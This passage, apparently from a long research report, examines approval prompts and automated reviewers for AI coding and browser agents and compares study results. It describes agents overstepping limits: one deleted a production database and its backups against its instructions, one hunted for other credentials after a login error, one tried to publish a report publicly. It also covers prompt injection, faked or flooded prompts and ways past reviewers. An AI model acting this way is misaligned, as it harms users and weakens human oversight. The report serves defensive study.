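If the script had only saved the total in the project folder, the mediator could have let it run without a prompt. The design is meant to reduce fatigue by prompting people only about actions that are risky or that the mediator can't explain.

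### What the prototype caught and how often it asked

Weng built a prototype in about 500 lines of Python and tested it on two public collections of commands compiled by others. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary programs on Unix-like systems, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. tldr-pages, a guide to normal use, supplied 28,798 example commands for 6,503 tools.

The prototype let 10.0% of the misuses pass silently and marked 87.0% of the ordinary commands as uninspectable. The full results, with some shares calculated from Weng's totals, are:

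| Result | Documented misuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompt that marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompt that named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |

The prototype therefore flagged 90% of the misuses, but in about two-thirds of those cases it only labelled the command "uninspectable" because it couldn't interpret it. A person would still have had to work out what was wrong. The prototype also applied that label more often to ordinary commands than to misuses, so the label alone would give people little reason to refuse.

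The prototype even let a larger share of misuses than of ordinary commands run without a prompt. This is partly because the misuses all involve well-known programs, many of which the prototype trusted, while the ordinary commands come from thousands of tools that most people never use. A developer who works with the same few dozen programs every day might see far fewer prompts than you would expect from the table.

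Not all of the 133 misuses that passed silently were equally serious:

| What the command did | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrote to a folder for temporary files | 85 |
| Used a dangerous feature that the prototype didn't recognise | 21 |
| Wrote a file in the project that could cause harm only when a later step used it | 19 |
| Did something harmless in itself, such as creating a folder | 8 |

The 21 unrecognised dangers, 1.6% of the collection, are the clearest failures. Weng intended the design to catch the 19 project files later, when another command used them, but describes its file tracking as imprecise.

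Weng also tested the prototype on 22 forged requests, and it revealed or flagged the problem in every one. This is weaker evidence because Weng wrote both the software and the test. An earlier version had also let no forged request through in Weng's own test, but it missed common misuses of trusted tools. Weng therefore treats the 10.0% as the more reliable result.

### How the trade-off brings fatigue back

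Whether a command triggers a prompt depends heavily on the trust list, the set of tools the mediator lets run without a prompt if it finds nothing dangerous. All 133 misuses that passed silently used a tool on this list. 83.4% of the ordinary commands were marked uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on it.

A longer list of trusted tools means fewer prompts but gives attackers more tools to misuse. Weng calls this tradeoff the "central tension" of the design and argues that a mediator can't avoid it if it only examines commands before they run.

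If an agent ran 100 commands like those in the ordinary collection, the user would see about 96 prompts, 87 of them with a warning that the mediator couldn't explain the command. Nearly all of those commands would be safe, so the user would soon stop reading the warning.

The mediator can flag 90% of misuses and still prevent few of them if the person approves most of what it flags. If users refused only 13.6% of the flagged misuses, the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the system would stop about 12% of all misuses. Clearer prompts might lead users to refuse more, but Weng's study had no human participants.

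Better analysis can catch more misuse without distrusting more tools. Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, partly by making the prototype detect more writes to sensitive places and more ways of reading passwords and keys. Weng didn't report how the change affected prompts for ordinary commands. Going much further probably requires watching what a program does while it runs, or limiting the damage it can do so that fewer actions need a prompt.

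### What Weng assumed

Weng built the parts that analyse a command, write the prompt and check the fingerprint. The protections that stop an agent from going around them were only assumed:

| Condition | What Weng built | What Weng assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt comes from the real action | Software that writes the prompt from a command | Every serious action reaches that software |
| The prompt includes the facts that matter | An analyser that decodes commands and reads scripts | Nothing, but the analyser is incomplete |
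| The agent can't alter the channel | Nothing | A secure display and a secure way to answer |
| The approval covers only that action | A fingerprint check, which refused all three substitutions in the test | The agent has no other way to run an action |

The assumptions are hard to meet. If an agent can reach the network by a route the mediator doesn't control, it can act without a prompt. If it can write to the terminal where the prompt appears, it may be able to fake one. Weng considers the channel weakest in a plain terminal on a shared computer and strongest on a separate device.

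The 10.0% and 87.0% therefore describe how the analyser classified lists of commands. They don't show how well a complete system would protect someone using a real agent.

### Two later systems that built more of the design

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies consent integrity to an agent that operates a web browser. When the agent is about to submit a form, the browser reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself and shows them in its own interface, where the web page can't draw. The default answer is "Deny". When the form is sent, the browser checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved.

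Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no prompt, 72% with an ordinary prompt based on the page's own labels, and 0% with the new prompt. The agent completed nearly as many legitimate tasks with the new prompt (78%) as with none (80%).

These results depend on a simulated user who refused every request that the new prompt marked as high-risk. The 0% means that the system exposed or blocked every attack in a set of 13 scenarios, but a busy person might still have approved some of the attacks it exposed.

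The browser system also avoided the flood of unexplained commands that Weng found. It asked for approval about once per legitimate task and blocked none of those tasks by mistake. A web form resembles a bank payment much more than a shell command does, because it has labelled fields for the recipient and the amount. Accurate prompts may therefore be practical for payments and messages well before they are for everything a coding agent does.

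Kodathala and colleagues put the mediator on a separate computer. The mediator sends the prompt to the user's phone, and after the user approves with a passkey, it runs its own stored copy of the action. In 609 simulated attacks with false descriptions, 54% succeeded when the prompt used the agent's description, and 3% succeeded when the prompt was based on the real action. In all of that 3%, the rules allowed the action without a prompt.

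The simulated user in that comparison checked every detail against the task, which few people would do. When another simulated user believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the accurate prompt. Removing the explanation cut that to 5%. The 15 language models showed no such effect, and nobody has tested it on people, but hiding the agent's explanation until the user asks for it has little downside.

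Accurate prompts also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The language models refused none of these requests when they were shown only the agent's description, but 16% when they were shown the real action. Most of these refusals happened because the test emails and files contained placeholder text, which the models flagged as suspicious. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

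The separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted window on the agent's own computer. But the tests did not include attacks that took over that computer's display, which is when a phone should help most.

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten toolkits that developers use to build agents. In four of the eight they could test for this, the action could change after approval. They measured flooding in seven, and none limited how many prompts an agent could raise in one run. An agent could therefore flood its user with approval prompts, as attackers do in push bombing after stealing a password. Limits helped only partly in their simulations, where flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

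### What an accurate prompt can leave out

A system can show the exact command and run only that command, yet still do something the user didn't expect. Wang set up a project in which the user had approved one harmless Git command, which saves changes to the project's history. A hook, which is a script that Git runs automatically, added other changed files before each save. In 9 of 20 runs, the save included a file that the approval didn't cover.

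Wang then tested a check that tied the approval to details such as the user, the session and the permitted command. It would have stopped only one of the nine, because in the other eight the agent ran exactly the command the user had approved. Wang built the project to produce this problem, so the 45% doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. The result does show that a mediator must look for scripts that run automatically as well as those the command names.

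A request can also be dangerous because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a report from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The prompt correctly names the file and the recipient, whom the user has approved, but it doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

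They asked 80 volunteers to judge requests like this one, with 20 people using each of four prompt designs:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
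| The same information, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the exact details still approved more than two in five harmful requests, because the details alone often didn't reveal the problem. They did better when the prompt included the user's original limits and the earlier steps. A sentence connecting those steps, such as one explaining that the attachment came from raw invoices, may have helped further, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

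Half of the requests in the study were harmful, and each person made only 12 decisions after two practice trials. People who approve requests all day would probably do worse. The better prompts took about twice as long to read as a short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, so this design suits a few important decisions rather than every command.

The software also can't show the connection unless it detects it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of the requests that broke the user's limits. The prompt would not have warned the user about the rest.

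### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt

Companies disagree about whether a prompt that misstates an action is a security flaw. Checkmarx reported this problem in Claude Code to Anthropic in August 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report but classified it as "Informative" and outside its threat model, the set of attacks it intends its products to withstand.

Checkmarx reported a related problem in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's coding assistant, that October. Microsoft replied that it was not a security vulnerability because the behaviour needed several unusual steps by the user, didn't occur reliably and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run. It closed the report in November without a fix, but said its engineers would look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

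Microsoft had a reasonable case. Checkmarx acknowledged that the display problem it demonstrated in Copilot Chat appeared only after the user had answered the prompt, so it added no risk there. Checkmarx was warning about what could happen if the same problem appeared before the user answered.

The dispute resumed in February 2026, when Wiz began reporting misleading or late prompts in six coding agents. Anthropic again rejected the report. It pointed out that Claude Code asks users to confirm they trust a folder before a session starts, and that the user in Wiz's scenario had also approved the specific edit.

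The best argument for this position is that a vendor's responsibility for its product has to end somewhere. Developers run other people's code all the time, and anyone who runs a malicious project has already given its author a way to cause harm. A coding agent can't guarantee that every project is safe to open. If vendors had to treat every harmful action a user approved as a product flaw, users would bear no responsibility for their decisions.

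Wiz replies that "informed consent requires accurate information". Someone may trust a folder enough to start work and still want to check individual changes, which is why the agent shows another prompt. If that prompt misstates what will change, the user hasn't agreed to the real change. It is also easier for the software to check what an edit will affect before it shows the prompt than for the user to stop and investigate.

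Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a flaw and released fixes between 22 May and 5 June 2026. Amazon said most customers would get the update automatically. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged Wiz's report but had not released fixes when Wiz published its findings on 8 July. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported that there was no evidence of real attacks using the flaw.

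Even an accurate prompt works as an approval step only if the agent waits for the answer before acting. Wiz found that Amazon's agent and Windsurf changed the file before the user had answered, so the buttons only let the user undo the change. By then, an attacker might already have used the access.

Anthropic also disputes the suggestion that it acted because of Wiz. It told Wiz on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had released a warning for such edits on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Anthropic says the warning arrived in Claude Code 2.1.32, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the warning may not have covered everything Wiz tested. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 onwards do warn users before the agent writes to sensitive files.

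Wiz has commercial interests too, since it sells a product that detects this kind of attack. Google owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, although Wiz reported the flaw in Google's agent along with the others.

Wiz has the stronger case on what a prompt should show. Anthropic can reasonably decline to protect people from every malicious project they open, but its prompts should still be accurate when the software can find out what an edit will change. Anthropic's warning suggests that it saw value in telling users this, whether or not it considered the omission a vulnerability.

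The classification still affects which flaws organisations hear about. Amazon's and Cursor's flaws received CVE numbers, the public identifiers security teams use to track known problems. Wiz lists none for Claude Code. A team that relied on CVE numbers would have learned about the misleading prompts in Amazon's and Cursor's products but not in Claude Code.

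## Deciding which agent actions still need a person's approval

Accurate prompts take too long to read for anyone to answer hundreds a day, so the designer of an approval step has to choose which actions a person should see and handle the rest another way.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

Three questions sort most actions: whether someone can undo the action, whom it affects, and whether data leaves the user's control. A designer can apply them like this:

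1. Find out what the action will do in this particular project. If nobody can tell, assume the worst answer to each question below.
2. Ask whether someone can undo it. A backup counts only if the agent can't delete that too.
3. Ask whether it affects only the user, or also colleagues, customers or the public.
4. Ask whether it sends data somewhere the user doesn't control, and how sensitive the data is.
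5. If the action is reversible, affects only the user and sends nothing out, let it run. If one answer is unfavourable, contain the action in a sandbox or send it to an automated reviewer. If it is irreversible and also affects other people or sends data out, ask a person. If the task never requires it and a mistake would be disastrous, ban it.

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* classifies agent actions by what they do, how sensitive the data is, and whether they affect other people, money or the physical world.

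The first step is necessary because the same command can do different things in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that cleans up and rebuilds a project. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means.

The procedure leaves out whether the user wanted the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, an agent may have permission to delete files when the user only asked it to list them.

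### Five ordinary actions

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Does data leave the user's control? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a project file | Nothing changes | The user | Only to the model's provider, if the model runs in the cloud | Let it run, but block files that hold passwords or keys |
| Editing project code | Yes, if an earlier version is saved | The user, until others get the code | No | Let it run |
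| Installing a package | Partly, since installation can run code | The user, and perhaps everyone who works on the project | Possibly | Sandbox it, and review packages the project doesn't already list |
| Sending an email | No | The recipients | Yes | Ask a person |
| Deleting a database | Only from a backup the agent can't reach | Everyone who relies on it | No | Ban it for live data, allow it for a disposable test copy |

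Although reading files changes nothing, a rule that allows all reading without approval would let an agent search for credentials. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and started searching settings files for other credentials.

Code edits are usually safe to allow without approval because developers can restore earlier versions from Git. They can recover only work they have saved there, so it helps to save a version before the agent starts. Some project files run automatically, as the Git hook did in Wang's experiment, so editing them deserves the same caution as running a command.

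A package is ready-made code that someone else wrote. By default, Anthropic's automated reviewer allows packages that the project already lists, because someone has already chosen them, whereas adding a new package means deciding whose code to trust.

Email is easier to handle as two actions, drafting and sending. An agent can draft a message without asking for approval, because the user can still delete the draft. It can ask only before sending.

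A designer who worried only about data leaks would miss actions like deleting a database, which sends no data out. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups with a single request, even though the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive operations. A model can fail to follow its instructions, so a reliable ban has to come from software the agent doesn't control, or from never giving the agent the database password.

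### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The agent can work inside it without prompts because it can do only limited damage there.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode.

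The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that a misconfigured sandbox may protect nothing. The agent can also damage anything inside the sandbox, including the project it is working on.

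A sandbox can also be used to try an action first. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and records what it changes. An automated reviewer then reads a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

They tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With the effects report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1.0% of the safe ones. Without the report, the same reviewer couldn't tell the two versions apart, so 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. With Claude Code's auto mode, which judges a command without running it, 62.7% of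 the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

These tasks favour Caper because they were designed to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command. The tests also included no attacker who knew about the trial run and delayed the damage until after it. Undoing works only for local changes. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which lets the agent act and then shows it a summary of the changes so that it can reverse them if necessary. On a broader set of 682 tasks, YoloFS left harm in 21.2%, no better than the 19.7% with no approval step. They attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent out.

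### How a broad allow-rule approves everything

An allow-rule is cheap, because the user answers only once. The risk depends on how much the rule covers.

A narrow rule might let the agent run one program that formats code, while a broad rule might allow every command that begins with "python", which runs programs written in the Python language. Those programs can delete files, read stored passwords, send data over the network or start any other program on the computer. The rule checks only the first word of the command, not the program that follows, so an agent that can edit project files can write any program and run it under the rule. The user has in effect approved every possible action, including those that would have triggered a prompt if attempted directly.

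Such rules are common. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar programs, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". It isn't clear whether those are shares of all active users, in which case about half had approved nearly everything, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter had.

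OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A "sizable minority" allowed all commands that start with "python", and one person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with the checks turned off.

When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code keeps narrow rules but suspends the broad ones it recognises until the user leaves that mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file would turn off permission prompts, the session starts in Manual mode instead. This prevents a downloaded project from removing the prompts meant to guard against it.

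Narrow rules take more effort, because the user needs many of them and still gets a prompt for anything new. Software could write them from the user's repeated approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn against treating those as a stable preference. Someone who has approved 20 similar requests may have stopped reading them, and a rule based on those clicks would keep approving requests that nobody reads. Salerno and colleagues also suggest letting users say whether a refusal covers one action or the whole approach, so that an agent doesn't try the same thing another way.

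### Rules limited to a folder or a recipient

A rule that covers only one tool can still be too broad. Agents often reach email, files and other services through connectors, and many products offer only "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for each one. Li and colleagues describe a user who chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool because the agent needs prices from a sales folder. The same permission later lets the agent search the user's whole home folder.

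The ConLeash system attaches a boundary to each approval. For example, a prompt might let the user allow searches of one file or of the whole sales folder. ConLeash then prompts again only for searches outside the chosen boundary. Users can also write rules in ordinary language that ban actions such as sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people who used AI agents, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the ordinary choices, in varying order. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary "Always Allow". ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions through because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

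Participants in a separate set of tasks wrote 48 bans, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

The study shows that people will use narrower permissions when the software offers them. Li and colleagues didn't report whether people also read the remaining prompts more carefully or refused dangerous requests more often. The sample was also small, with only sixteen people.

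In a separate test, the team replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, and "Always Allow" flagged none. Auto mode blocked only six, but it checks for actions that seem dangerous in themselves and doesn't record the limits of earlier approvals, and many of the 291 may have been harmless.

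ConLeash adds a delay because it uses a language model to work out the boundary of each action, which took 4.69 seconds on average. The team expects that preparing and storing results in advance would remove most of this delay.

### Policies that users write in advance

A user can also set rules before the agent starts. This seems to combine the advantages of both approaches, since the person still decides, but only once, calmly and with no task waiting.

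Yan's simulated day, mentioned earlier, tested this idea. The 113 participants, US adults who didn't work in software, supervised 18 agent actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The first group was asked to approve every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

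| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated group, but that difference was less certain after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

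Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

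It isn't clear why this group approved more. They may have felt that they had already made the important decision when they wrote the rules. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Yan also recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when those people were excluded.

The four categories were broad. Neither "allow" nor "never" for all spending suits a person who wants an airport ride but not a lounge pass, and "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Rules with a spending limit or a named recipient might have worked better. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to test a permission system.

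### Anthropic's automated reviewer

An automated reviewer removes most prompts without asking the user to write any rules. Claude Code's auto mode handles an action in one of three ways:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do actions that a narrow allow-rule covers.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through Git.
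3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of web pages, because hostile instructions usually arrive that way. As a result, the reviewer lacks some context. If the agent wants to cancel a particular job, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

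Anthropic has since started telling the reviewer whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In one case inside Anthropic, the reviewer blocked an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons through the decision before it answers. The March results show what the second stage gains and loses:

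| | Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | Artificial attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If an agent proposes 10,000 ordinary actions and 10 that overreach, then at these rates the first stage alone would wrongly block 850 ordinary actions and catch about nine of the 10 that overreach. Both stages together would wrongly block 40 and catch about eight. The second stage therefore avoids about 810 needless interruptions but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That may be a good trade if the action would delete a test file, but not a customer database.

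In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or ends the session if no user is available. This stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through. But it also leaves the user with decisions that are hard to make, because they may not have followed the work and the agent has just attempted several things that looked dangerous.

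### Which results can be compared

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

For later tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

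In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a prompt-injection evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned, testing 72 scenarios 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off and no approval prompts, an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode's reviewer. OpenAI's automated reviewer made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reducing the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

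The attacks could still sometimes succeed, even though none did in these tests. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not 10 independent tests, and even 72 independent scenarios without a success would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure for OpenAI may be out of date. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

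*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of overreaching actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. This was partly because many of the changes were project file edits that the reviewer never checks.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting records from a live database. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't measure how often agents cause harm in general. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

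| Result for auto mode | What the percentage is a share of | Source of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% blocked | Ordinary actions | Anthropic employees' work |
| 17% missed | Overreaching actions | Employees' sessions, where someone noticed a problem |
| 7% missed | Attacks | Artificial attacks inserted into real sessions |
| 0% succeeded | Prompt-injection attempts | 72 test scenarios |
| 2.4% contained serious harm | Flagged sessions | Users who let Anthropic analyse their data |

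Only results from the same test can be compared fairly, such as one stage against two in March, or Apollo's attacks before and after the changes. The 17% and 7% miss rates come from different cases, so the drop between them doesn't show progress. Nor can either be compared with the 11% that the reviewer missed in Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers. The 0% isn't comparable with any of these miss rates, because an attack also fails when the agent ignores it and the reviewer has nothing to block.

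### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI combines its reviewer with a sandbox. The agent works inside the sandbox, and the reviewer decides only whether it may cross the boundary. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that the feature changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits.

Of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot, 720 crossed the boundary. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

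Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approves 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, or 99.93% of all actions if those inside the sandbox count as approved. The approval rate therefore depends heavily on which actions are counted. On artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack and drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says that many of those misses were too minor to block.

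OpenAI's 90.3% comes from artificial cases and Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real ones, so the figures don't show which company's reviewer is better. OpenAI reports that its testers misled its reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and that the reviewer can't detect harm that happens inside the sandbox.

### Outright bans

A ban is the best protection against approval fatigue because it needs no one's attention. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own bans.

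Bans also stop legitimate work. If that happens often, people will switch to a mode without the ban and lose the other protections too. A ban therefore suits actions that are both very harmful and almost never necessary.

A ban also works only if the software recognises the banned action. In tests on artificial sessions, ConLeash blocked about 96% of the steps that broke a user's ban. It missed some because its rules couldn't express certain distinctions, such as that between a colleague's email address and an outsider's. Removing the agent's access is more dependable where possible, since an agent without a database password can't delete the database even if a reviewer approves it.

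### What permission systems still lack

Michael and Roesner compared 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026 and looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and predictable enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Twelve proposals kept effort low, 11 had formal rules and 12 had predictable enforcement, but none had all three.

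Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. This is a serious gap, because people make mistakes when granting access, and their needs change. Six proposals also didn't define which attacks they were meant to stop.

The five commercial agents did better on changing permissions but tended towards extremes, either prompting frequently or relying on an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. When Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude still created an email draft without asking. A draft is reasonable to allow under the procedure above, but the setting's name implied a prompt, and no other setting would have forced one. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke an old session's access to a folder.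 ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, which could open Gmail without the approval that the ordinary chat required.

The companies may have changed these products since the tests, but the findings still suggest checking, before adopting an agent, whether users can see which decisions a model made for them and whether they can revoke a permission.

### Whether people read prompts better when there are fewer

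All of these methods reduce the number of prompts, and their supporters often assume that people will read the remaining ones more carefully. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI agents. A good test would randomly assign people to see few or many harmless prompts over several days of their own work, include the same dangerous requests for everyone, and compare how often each group caught them.

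The indirect evidence on whether the number of prompts matters is mixed. Anthropic's testers and the participants in Bravo-Lillo's dialog-box study noticed less as they saw more prompts, which suggests that it does. But the students in Vance and colleagues' field experiment also became less attentive, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day.

Yan's study comes closest to a test with agents. People who got 18 prompts approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, and people who got 10 approved 46.1%. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that fewer prompts helped. The 10-prompt group should have had an advantage, since seven of their prompts were for overreaching actions, compared with seven of 18 for the other group. Perhaps they trusted the reviewer to have removed anything bad. The task also took only a couple of minutes, so the 18-prompt group may not have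 had time to get tired.

The content of a prompt can matter even when the number of prompts stays the same, as it did in the study by Hossain and colleagues. But participants rated the workload of the most informative design at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for a short description. That is a practical reason to show fewer prompts, because people are more likely to put up with a demanding one if they rarely see it.

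Even with fewer prompts, users may still approve dozens of harmless requests for each dangerous one. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and a sandbox reduces the prompts to 720, as in OpenAI's snapshot, then at most one prompt in 72 is dangerous. Designers who remove prompts can be sure of saving time, but they should measure the catch rate again before claiming that people now read more carefully.

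## Handling consent screens when an agent can click them

The procedure in the previous section calls for a person to decide whether an app gets access to an account. But an agent working in a browser where its user is signed in can click "Allow" on a consent screen. The service then receives a valid request from the user's session, and nothing in that request shows whether the user or the agent made the decision.

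Consent phishing is easier when an agent can click the consent screen, because the attacker no longer has to deceive a person. It may be enough to put text on a page that the agent reads, such as a shared document or a support ticket. The user may never see the consent screen, in which case making it clearer won't help them.

Browsers normally prevent scripts on one site from reading pages on another. An agent bypasses this restriction without breaking any rule, because it reads a page on one site and then acts on another.

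### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority to carry out another party's instructions. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into code the computer can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the company let it write files in its home folder, which also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the billing file's name. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

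Hardy points out that the code for writing the output had been correct. It became unsafe when the company gave the compiler extra authority, because the compiler couldn't specify whether it was acting for the company or the customer. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, since some people had good reasons to write to that folder, and the company would have had to update a list of forbidden files whenever it added a sensitive one.

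Hardy's solution was a capability, which both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file but could not supply one for the billing records without already having access to them.

A browser agent has the same weakness. It acts with the authority of the user's signed-in session, and a web page can supply the name of the app that gets access. Websites already defend against a similar attack, in which one site makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is signed in. They usually check that the request came from their own form. An agent's request passes this check because the agent opens and submits the genuine form.

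### How often agents granted access without authorisation

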